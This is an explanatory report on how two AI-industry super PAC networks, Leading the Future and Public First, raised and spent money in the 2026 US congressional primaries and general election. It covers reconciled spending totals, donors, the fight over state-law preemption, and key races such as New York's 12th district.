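# Why AI super PACs spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries and $8.5 million before the general election

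## The two networks and the rules they spend under

Leading the Future and Public First, the two largest networks of US political groups backed by AI money, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. By October 26, eight days before the general election, they had spent about $8.5 million on it. The figures come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for the news site The Intercept.

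In elections for Congress, each party first holds a primary, in which voters choose its nominee. Some states add a runoff if no candidate wins enough votes. The nominees then face each other in the general election, which in 2026 fell on November 3. A seat is safe when race raters, independent analysts who publish forecasts for each seat, expect one party to win it easily. Many districts are safe, and in those the favored party's primary in effect picks the member of Congress. A race is contested when raters consider its outcome in doubt, though each rater draws the line slightly differently. Contested races decide which party controls the House and the Senate.

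### Super PACs, nonprofits and what they must report

In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that corporations and unions could spend without limit on elections. Super PACs emerged that year from a later lawsuit, *SpeechNow v. FEC*, and decisions by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports and enforces the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts to elect or defeat federal candidates, but it may not give money to a candidate or a party. Its donors can be individuals, companies, unions or other political committees, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

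Super PACs report their spending, mostly on advertising, as independent expenditures. *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, an archived FEC page, defines these as spending that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate, without cooperation with any candidate, campaign or party.

Under the rules in the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Committees must total their primary and general election spending separately, even for the same candidate, so anyone can compare the two from the filings. A count that stops before election day may omit air time booked for the following week, because the reporting deadline runs from when an ad reaches the public.

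Super PACs disclose their donors more slowly, in periodic reports. The FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* calendar set an October 15 deadline for reporting money received through September 30. For committees active in the general election, the FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)* set deadlines of October 22 for activity from October 1 to 14 and December 3 for activity from October 15 to November 23. A donation made on October 15 could therefore remain undisclosed until December 3, a month after the election.

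Each network also includes a 501(c)(4) group, a type of nonprofit that may engage in politics within limits and generally doesn't have to identify its donors. Critics call this funding "dark money". According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, if a nonprofit runs an ad that names a candidate and praises or attacks the candidate's record on AI but avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to report the total it raised in an annual filing to the tax authorities. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor, so the nonprofit's own donors usually remain undisclosed.

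### Who runs the networks and who paid for them

The networks have nearly the same shape. Each has a lead super PAC, a super PAC for candidates of either party, and a nonprofit.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
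| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Further super PAC | Building the Future | none |
| 501(c)(4) group | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, Josh Vlasto | Chris Stewart, Brad Carson |

Leading the Future, the first of the two networks to launch, claimed more than $100 million in commitments in its launch announcement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Moffatt runs Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republicans. Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and later chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. In the announcement, the network promised independent expenditures in "both primary and general elections", so pulling back after the primaries was not part of its stated plan.

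Very few people funded Leading the Future. Its first FEC filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists $50.1 million in contributions from August 15 to December 31, 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $12.5 million each. The remaining $100,000 came from Perplexity, an AI search company. OpenAI is not listed as a donor, so "OpenAI-linked", a common label for the network, refers to the Brockmans and to investors in the company. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a public database of political spending.

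The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, far more than its filings show. The lead committee took in $50.3 million, including interest, and Think Big and American Mission added $750,000 from the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The other $74 million or so is not in the three super PACs' reports and is presumably in pledges, the nonprofit or state-level committees that do not file with the FEC.

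Leading the Future mainly funds the network's other committees. In its first months it gave $10 million to the two party arms and made no independent expenditures of its own. American Mission had raised only $250,000 from outside the network by Citation Needed's count, yet it had spent $16.3 million. Looking at a single committee therefore gives a misleading picture of the network, and adding up every committee's receipts risks counting transfers twice. Building the Future, which supports candidates friendly to data centers, joined late and began running ads only in mid-October 2026.

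Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, announced Public First in November 2025 to promote AI safeguards and counter the industry's $100 million, according to a news item that the Institute for Family Studies republished. Eth noted at the time, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, that they planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections.

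Its best-known backer is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but the company's money went to the nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift in February. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. This was a personal donation, and the super PAC can spend it for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) explained. Citation Needed's *Public First* page lists about $3.15 million under Anthropic's name, all of it personal gifts from Amodei and five employees.

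Carson told Axios in the spring that Public First Action had more than $50 million on hand (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). Anthropic, which had given its first $20 million, was then the only disclosed donor, so more than $30 million must have come from donors the public cannot identify. Public First Action's network campaigns for transparency from AI companies, but it has disclosed less about its own donors than Leading the Future, whose largest donors are named in FEC filings. Donors to Build American AI, which is on Leading the Future's side, are also secret.

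### What divides them

Leading the Future wants light federal regulation of AI. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that the network's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, along with the politicians who support them, and that it argues for a national approach to standards and safeguards. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Vlasto said the network's candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI" that creates jobs and protects children and other users. Build American AI promotes the same idea to voters and legislators, and planned to spend at least $10 million on ads in its first months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Companies fear that individual states will overregulate, the report said,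 and they do not want to follow different rules in different places.

The legal tool for this is federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That description is hostile, but the real dispute is over preemption, because Public First's side also says it wants a federal framework. Anthropic's February statement lists a "robust" federal framework among Public First Action's goals, along with opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. The other goals are transparency rules for the most advanced developers, export controls on AI chips, and regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

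The two sides therefore disagree about whether federal rules should come before preemption and how strict those rules should be. The safety side would lose little from preemption if Congress passed a strict law. But if Congress passed a weak one, or only barred states from acting, preemption would remove most of the existing binding rules, because states have done most of the legislating so far. Attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 against opposition from both parties. A handful of new members could matter to a third attempt, so both networks have reason to care about individual House seats whichever party holds the chamber.

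New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is one of the laws at stake. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote the bill in the State Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's network paid for ads against Bores, and Public First's network paid for ads supporting him. Both networks spent far more on this race than on any other primary.

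### The crypto model

Both networks use a form that Fairshake, a super PAC set up by cryptocurrency companies and investors, had already used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake showed how an industry with one legislative goal could spend a large fund on both parties at once. One of its two affiliates, Protect Progress, supported Democrats, and the other, Defend American Jobs, supported Republicans. By May 2024 the three groups had raised more than $100 million (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz had given or promised $47 million of that, and the crypto company Ripple had just announced another $25 million. Figures for the final spending vary with what they include. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* says that crypto corporations put more than $170 million toward the 2024 congressional races, while a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's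 official website puts Fairshake's spending at $200 million.

Fairshake supported allies in both parties and spent heavily against a few opponents as a warning to others. In the California Senate primary it spent about $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, a Democrat and a critic of the industry. That autumn it spent about $40 million in Ohio to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and about $10 million each to help Democrats win Senate seats in Michigan and Arizona. Politicians it had neither supported nor attacked could see from these races how it might treat them, and the size of its unspent fund added to the pressure.

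The Ohio, Michigan and Arizona races were all contested general elections, and Ohio was Fairshake's largest single target. Stopping after the primaries was not part of Fairshake's 2024 model, so an imitator that does so is departing from it.

Leading the Future descends directly from Fairshake. Vlasto helped lead Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz is a principal donor to both. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future faces friction from attacking both parties. Moore (2025) recalls in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that Conway, a major Democratic donor, was furious with Fairshake in 2024 over a $12 million purchase. Conway later gave $500,000 to the Democratic arm of Leading the Future's network. Public First adopted the same structure to oppose Leading the Future. Eth had earlier predicted that the AI industry would reach something close to crypto's political dominance "unless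 something changes", and saw Public First's arrival as that change.

### What critics say

Public Citizen, a nonprofit that campaigns against corporate money in politics, calls Leading the Future and Fairshake "corporate supremacist" super PACs, meaning they put their backers' business interests ahead of any party or candidate. Common Dreams reported that the advocacy group Demand Progress built a website to show voters which candidates the network is "buying". In the spring, several organizations wrote to a group of Democrats asking them to refuse the network's help. Citation Needed says that moving money through several committees and a nonprofit obscures where it came from. That charge is fair for Build American AI but only partly fair for the super PACs, because their transfers and original donors are both on file.

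The main suspicion about Public First is that Anthropic supports rules that would help its own business. Anthropic replies that the policies mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare smaller rivals. This answer is reasonable on transparency but weaker on chip export controls, which would burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors and not Anthropic, whatever their merits as security policy. The Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter campaign finance law, objects to both sides. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups, including Anthropic's gifts, and argues that sums this large drown out everyone else, whatever policy they support.

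Both networks also draw criticism for hiding their focus on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) pointed to bland names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and to ads that never mention AI, including one for Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open House seat in Texas. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found an ad that praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior". In Utah, Think Big told voters that they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". Leading the Future's network supported both Gober and McAdams.

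## What The Intercept counted

Sledge published the analysis on October 29, 2026, and it covers spending up to October 26. The amounts come from FEC records, which list the election each independent expenditure concerns. Sledge combined these records with independent race ratings to separate contested races from safe ones. By this count, 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

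The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports a general election total of $8.5 million. Leading the Future spent $7.4 million of that and Public First spent $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a news site's summary of the analysis. Public First had spent nothing on general election races until a few days before the cutoff. These sums include only FEC independent expenditures, so they exclude other spending such as the nonprofits' issue ads.

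The Intercept disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI. It filed the case in federal court in 2024 over the use of its copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT, and the case was still open when the analysis came out. OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, so readers have reason to be careful with the article's interpretation, including the claim in its headline that "Everyone Hates AI". The lawsuit matters less for the totals, because anyone can recalculate them from FEC records and other counts are close.

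### The size of the fall

The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. The general election spending was 14% of the $59.2 million total.

A single race accounts for much of that gap. The networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in New York's 12th district, or 42% of their primary money. Without that race, the primary total is $29.4 million and the ratio falls to about 3.5 to 1. On Citation Needed's lists, neither network spent as much as $2 million on any other primary candidate, so the lower ratio is a better guide to how they treated an ordinary race.

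The general election figure also left out later spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED report that Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election. Adding Public First's $1.1 million gives at least $11.1 million for both networks. The total is probably higher, since Public First had only just begun to spend.

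| | Primaries | General election | Ratio | General election share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge's count, to October 26 | $50.7M | $8.5M | 6.0 to 1 | 14% |
| The same, without Bores's race | $29.4M | $8.5M | 3.5 to 1 | 22% |
| With the later figure for Leading the Future | $50.7M | at least $11.1M | at most 4.6 to 1 | at least 18% |
| The same, without Bores's race | $29.4M | at least $11.1M | at most 2.6 to 1 | at least 27% |

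The fall is real in every row, but its size varies by more than a factor of two.

### What the 5% measures

The 5% cannot be a share of general election spending, because 5% of $8.5 million is $425,000, and Leading the Future alone had spent more than that on contested races. Bot Mutiny reported that 31% of the network's $7.4 million, or about $2.3 million, went to races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated as competitive.

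The 5% must therefore be a share of everything the networks spent in the cycle, including the primaries. Five percent of $59.2 million is about $3 million, though anything from about $2.7 million to $3.3 million would round to 5%. If Leading the Future supplied $2.3 million of the $3 million, Public First supplied about $700,000, a little over half of its $1.1 million. That is plausible, so the two percentages are compatible.

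Contested races received about $3 million, which was roughly a third of the networks' general election spending but only 5% of their total spending. The one-third share looks much less like avoidance than the 5% share, which is low partly because the networks spent so little on the general election overall.

The result also depends on who rates the races. All the money Leading the Future spent on contested races went to one candidate, Senator Darline Graham, a Republican from South Carolina. If a rater had judged her seat one step less competitive, the share of the network's money that went to contested races would have dropped from 31% to zero.

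Raters draw the line between competitive and safe races in different places. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted a general election race as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it "Toss-up" or "Lean". This excludes seats rated "Likely" for one party, which another analyst could reasonably include. Citation Needed's *Elections*, part of the tracker that White runs, uses Senate ratings as of October 20 and House ratings as of October 23. If a seat looked safe in July but became competitive by October, money spent there in July therefore counts as spending on a competitive race.

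Primaries have no equivalent scale, so White counted a primary as competitive when the polls were close. A seat can be safe in November and still have a hard-fought primary, as New York's 12th did. White found that 72% of all AI and crypto super PAC money went to competitive races. This is consistent with the 5% because the 72% includes primaries and the crypto industry's very large spending on the Ohio Senate race.

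By election day, Leading the Future's committees had spent $4.8 million on Graham, Stan reported, about twice the $2.3 million implied by the October 26 figures. Much of the increase probably came from Building the Future, which started late. It spent $2.51 million, all of it on Graham, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026), a page in a campaign finance tracker run by a publication that covers AI politics. With the extra money, contested races took nearly half of Leading the Future's general election spending. Counting Public First's estimated $700,000, they accounted for about 9% of both networks' combined spending over the cycle. WIRED's description of the $10 million as going mostly to safe seats still holds, though only narrowly when measured in dollars.

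### Which network cut back more

Sledge's $50.7 million combines the two networks. Splitting it takes some estimation.

Leading the Future had spent $37.6 million over the whole cycle by early December, according to Citation Needed's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. About $10 million of that went to the general election, which leaves an estimated $27.6 million for the primaries. Subtracting the earlier general election figure of $7.4 million, which runs through October 26, would leave $30.2 million, but it would wrongly count money spent in the last eight days of the campaign as primary spending.

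On October 22, Citation Needed put Public First's total spending at $23.3 million. The group began spending on the general election at about that time, so nearly all of that money must have gone to the primaries.

The two estimates add up to $50.9 million, within $200,000 of Sledge's total. Some of that closeness is luck, because "about $10 million" could easily be off by half a million, but the totals probably wouldn't be this close if the split were badly wrong. The tracker's figures for Bores's race are also close to Sledge's. It lists $13.2 million from Public First supporting Bores and $8.2 million from Leading the Future opposing him, for a total of $21.4 million, compared with Sledge's $21.3 million.

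| Estimates | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $27.6M | $23.3M |
| Primaries without Bores's race | $19.4M | $10.1M |
| General election to October 26 | $7.4M | $1.1M |
| Fall | 73% | 95% |
| Fall without Bores's race | 62% | 89% |

By these estimates, Public First cut its spending much more steeply than Leading the Future did, even without Bores's race. The later figure of $10 million reduces Leading the Future's drop to 64%, or 48% without Bores's race.

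Late spending by Public First could narrow the gap between its decline and Leading the Future's. Its Democratic arm had made $18.49 million in independent expenditures by December 1, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), compared with $16 million on Citation Needed's tracker in October. If all of the $2.5 million difference were late general election spending, it would put Public First's decline at 89%. To match Leading the Future's 64%, Public First would have needed to spend about $8.4 million on the general election.

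Most of the $2.5 million probably comes from the trackers counting the same filings differently, not from late spending. Stan puts Public First's support for Bores at about $15 million, $1.8 million more than Citation Needed does, and that race ended in June.

One possible reason is repeated entries. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* listed a digital ad purchase of exactly $294,142 for Bores six times between June 15 and June 17. A tracker has to decide whether these are six installments of one campaign or whether some are corrected reports of a purchase already on file. Transformer's software automatically replaces earlier filings with amended ones, according to its *About This Tracker*. It could still count a purchase twice if a committee reported it twice without marking the second report as an amendment. If the higher figure for Bores is right, the networks' primary total was closer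 to $52.5 million, and the overall ratio was 6.2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

The trackers hardly differ on Leading the Future. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) reports $18.79 million in independent expenditures by Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, and Citation Needed reports $18.7 million. Transformer also lists Think Big's total spending by October 14 as $23.09 million, which includes costs beyond independent expenditures. Adding up each committee's total spending would therefore produce a much larger sum than Sledge's, partly because of transfers between committees.

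### Why the total for all AI super PACs is larger

By White's count, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day, almost $20 million more than The Intercept's total of $59.2 million.

Most of the difference comes from which committees are counted. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million and Public First spent roughly $24.4 million through October 26, for a total of $62 million. The other $17 million or so came from AI-focused committees outside the two networks, apart from whatever Public First spent in the final days. According to Citation Needed's list of expenditures, two of these committees, Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, bought ads for Bores in June. Fortune (2026) reported that all the super PACs favoring AI safety spent a combined $19 million supporting Bores. That is $4 million to $6 million more than Public First alone spent on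 him, depending on the source for Public First's figure, so his primary may account for as much as a third of the $17 million.

A larger figure, $250 million, also circulated around the election. It adds $170.5 million from crypto super PACs to the AI total, so it is a poor measure of AI spending alone. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) still used the $250 million figure on November 13, so reports filed in the ten days after the vote had not changed it much.

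The committees' post-election reports became public later, late on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). They are more likely to change what is known about donors than to change the totals here, because the 24-hour reports had already covered the last ads.

### How the calendar affects the comparison

Counts from the summer show roughly when the spending slowed. By the end of June, the two largest AI political action committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates, according to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In early July, Citation Needed's *Networks* put spending at $24.7 million for Leading the Future and $20.8 million for Public First, a total of $45.5 million. An NPR story carried by WYSU (2026) cited a similar figure of $43.3 million for AI-focused super PACs from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that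 tracks political money.

The networks had spent about 77% of the $59.2 million by early July, soon after Bores lost. They spent the other $13.7 million or so over the next three and a half months, including about $5 million on the remaining primaries.

The primary season was also much longer. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, had made $243,525 in independent expenditures by the end of 2025, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a*. The general election period begins in each state once the parties have nominees, so its start date varies. On July 2, American Mission spent $252,901 on Kevin Hern's general election campaign for the Senate in Oklahoma, while other states' primaries were still weeks away.

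The two periods differ in length, so this comparison uses monthly rates. The networks spent about $6.5 million a month from December 2025 to early July, and about $3.9 million a month from then until October 26. Without Bores's race, the earlier rate drops to about $3.5 million a month, so the networks were spending at least as fast in other races after early July as before. Leading the Future's spending rose from about $2.4 million a month before early July to $3.3 million a month between then and election day.

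These monthly rates are rougher than the split between primaries and general election, because the payment date can be far from the date an ad runs. In August, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed $315,803 in mail and television advertising for Dan Koh, a candidate in Massachusetts, with the date February 27. The committee had apparently paid months ahead for ads that ran in August. Sorting by payment date would count that money in February. Sledge's totals aren't affected if they follow the election label on each filing.

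A steady monthly rate is still unusual for an election year, since most outside groups spend far more in the fall. In races with a declared result, outside groups spent $3.2 billion on the general election and $777.4 million on primaries, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which used filings through November 13. About 80% of that money went to the general election, compared with 14% for the AI networks as of October 26. But the biggest spenders on that list are super PACs fighting over which party controls Congress, and an industry that wants allies in both parties has less reason to concentrate its spending in the fall.

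Crypto super PACs are a fairer comparison, because the AI networks copied their model. Adding up the categories in a chart by White gives about $77 million for primaries and $94 million for the general election, a general election share of 55%. The crypto industry spent about $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. If all of it was for the general election, the share without Ohio drops to 28%. Without Bores's race, the AI networks' share was at least 27%. Removing a general election race from one total and a primary from the other was bound to bring the two shares closer, so their similarity doesn't prove that the industries behaved alike. But most of the original gap comes from the crypto industry's heavy spending against Sherrod Brown in Ohio in the fall and the AI networks' fight over Alex Bores in New York in the spring.

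## Where the money went in the primaries and the general election

### New York's 12th District

The most expensive primary was for Democrat Jerry Nadler's House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made Alex Bores its main target there, probably because of the RAISE Act. For *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) interviewed Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. According to Kovacevich, Leading the Future wanted to show politicians that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First wanted to show them that they could count on its support.

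White told NPR the day before the vote that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law in the next couple of years, Michigan Public reported. She thought the super PACs were mostly sending a message to other candidates, which would explain why they spent so much on a single seat.

Part of the support for Bores came from You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). About $19 million in AI money supported Bores and about $8 million opposed him, so the race is a poor test of what the attacks could do on their own.

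Bores was also practically the only candidate Leading the Future attacked, so if the network meant to frighten politicians, it relied almost entirely on his example. According to Citation Needed, the network had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans by early July. The other two-thirds of its money went to supporting candidates.

Leading the Future could beat Bores without gaining a vote in Congress for lighter regulation, because the front-runner, Micah Lasher, also favored regulating the industry. Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. No AI company spent heavily to elect him, though Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million.

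Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment, and then promised much the same AI agenda as Bores.

Neither network got what it had paid for. Kovacevich said Public First had wanted to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Leading the Future got the defeat but did not celebrate it. When Axios asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, took the muted reply as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the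 loss.

Calvin went further and argued that the attacks had helped Bores. Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and Calvin believed the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Bores later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny.

The rise is real, but its cause is hard to isolate. A little-known state assemblyman starting a House race usually has room to gain support, and few such candidates have $19 million in outside spending behind them. Calvin's argument also combines two effects. Voters may have warmed to Bores because they disliked the people attacking him. Or the attacks may have brought in rival donors whose ads increased his support, which would have happened even if voters had no view of the AI industry. The second effect almost certainly occurred,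 since Public First exists to counter Leading the Future. Measuring the first effect separately would require polling from the weeks between the first attacks and the first large purchases of supporting ads.

The result was a mixed warning to other politicians. Bores's loss could worry legislators, but the winner also backed AI regulation, so the race did not show that backing it ruins a candidate's chances. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won election to the state Senate the same week, after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and openly criticizing AI super PAC money.

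Kovacevich thought a second battle of this kind was unlikely. The 12th district race had been the largest single item in the networks' primary spending, but they had no reason to spend there in the fall because the Democratic nominee was certain to win.

### The other primaries

The two camps had also opposed each other in Illinois's 2nd district, three months before the New York race and on a smaller scale. According to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026), Think Big spent more than $1 million there supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former Democratic congressman, and Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against him. Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner. The Illinois race contradicts Kovacevich's description of New York as the only race so far in which both camps had opposed each other.

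Public First could count that as a win, though Jackson had obvious weaknesses, including a 2013 guilty plea in a fraud case. Miller also had help from Fairshake, which spent more than $800,000 against another of her rivals, the progressive state legislator Robert Peters.

Leading the Future did better in Illinois's 8th district, where it backed Melissa Bean, who won the Democratic nomination. It spent $1.14 million supporting her, according to figures compiled from FEC data by Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation.

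In Texas, the network concentrated on open Republican seats. American Mission spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, The Texas Tribune reported, and both won their nominations in March. It also spent almost $130,000 on Jace Yarbrough, who became the nominee when the second-place finisher withdrew from the runoff. These sums were small compared with the spending in New York, but large for the races. American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf.

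The network was more cautious with Tom Sell, a businessman running for an open seat around Lubbock. American Mission stayed out of the first round, in which Sell took 40% of the vote, more than double the share of any rival. It then spent about $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff. Backing a candidate at that stage carries little risk, and a candidate who wins may be just as grateful as if the support had come earlier.

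Public First's Texas spending was smaller and its choices were less uniform. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent close to $150,000 on Colin Allred, a Democrat who wanted a federal AI framework that would leave state laws in force, which is also Public First's position. But its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, who called for uniform national rules and hoped to help make President Trump's AI framework law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws considered too burdensome. On preemption, the main issue dividing the networks, Mealer sounded closer to Leading the Future.

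Defending Our Values also spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz before the March primary in Texas's 35th district. By late October, De La Cruz and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat in North Carolina's 4th district, had each received more than $1 million from groups skeptical of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Transformer recorded a win in Foushee's district for the candidate the AI money supported. In North Carolina's 1st district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican nomination.

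| Primary | Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (D) | Alex Bores | $8.1M against (Leading the Future), $13.2M to $15M for (Public First) | Lost |
| Illinois 2nd (D) | Jesse Jackson Jr. | Over $1M for (Leading the Future), about $1M against (Public First) | Lost |
| Illinois 8th (D) | Melissa Bean | $1.14M for (Leading the Future) | Won |
| Texas 10th (R) | Chris Gober | $747,000 for (Leading the Future) | Won |
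| Texas 8th (R) | Jessica Steinmann | $511,000 for (Leading the Future) | Won |
| North Carolina 1st (R) | Laurie Buckhout | $509,000 for (Leading the Future) | Won |

Few of the ads this money bought mentioned AI, though some that The Texas Tribune described came fairly close. Steinmann's included promises to "promote and advance American innovation," support the police and lower the cost of living. Gober's referred to technology investment in Texas that would "defeat China." Brown found that the AI and crypto groups' ads and fliers in Illinois focused on resisting President Trump and only occasionally alluded to the groups' industries.

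Adam Green, who co-founded the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, complained to Brown that corporate interests were passing off their candidates as "fearless progressives." The ads gave little information about who had paid for them and why. But the fact that they did not mention AI is weak evidence that the networks feared the subject. A group that wants a friendly member of Congress will run whatever ad wins the primary, and in a Texas Republican primary that is probably an ad about Trump.

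### What the win records are worth

By early summer, Leading the Future had been on the winning side in 25 of 28 primaries, with two still undecided, according to the CNBC article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races, losing only Bores's. If the two undecided races are among Leading the Future's 28, it had lost only once, presumably with Jackson, and its wins include Bores's defeat by a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act.

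Win records like these depend heavily on which races a group enters. Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win. White found that Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in the primary for Massachusetts's 6th district, where he led by 15 to 20 points. Fox News reported that Leading the Future put $1.5 million into several reliably Republican districts in April. Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates. Zac Moffatt said success in earlier primaries had allowed the network to "expand our footprint."

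White classified 171 contests that AI and crypto super PACs entered during the cycle. Of these, 44 (26%) were competitive, 105 were safe bets, and 20 had a likely winner. Neither industry's main networks backed an underdog. White did not separate AI from crypto in this count, but if the AI networks chose races in the same proportions, about ten of the 39 primaries in their combined records were competitive.

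Measured in dollars, the primaries look much more competitive. Sledge found that most of the $50.7 million went to races whose outcome was in doubt. Bores's race accounts for $21.3 million of the total, so about $4.1 million in other close races would be enough to make a majority. The networks spent heavily on one close primary and moderately on many others, a good number of which their candidates would probably have won anyway.

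The New York race also skews the party totals. White found that $50.2 million of spending by all AI super PACs benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. About $27 million of the Democratic total was spent on the fight over Bores, including attacks on him, which White's method counts as helping other Democrats. Without that race, Republicans benefited more, by about $29 million to $23 million.

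### The general election

Leading the Future's fall spending leaned further toward Republicans. By early July, it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. According to Rouhandeh, groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats by the end of October. Those groups may include some outside Leading the Future's network, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. But that probably doesn't fully explain why support rose by $9 million for Republicans and by less than $4 million for Democrats.

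Most of this money went to safe seats, where the network had little prospect of changing who won. But not every safe seat had a comfortable margin in 2026. American Mission spent $590,428, according to Stan, backing Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana's 1st district. That race was still too close to call the morning after the election.

Buckhout's race in North Carolina shows the change from spring to fall most clearly. Leading the Future spent half a million dollars on her in the primary, but White lists no money from the network for her competitive general election against the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. Guardrails Alliance, which is independent of both networks, spent $612,000 against her, and Davis won.

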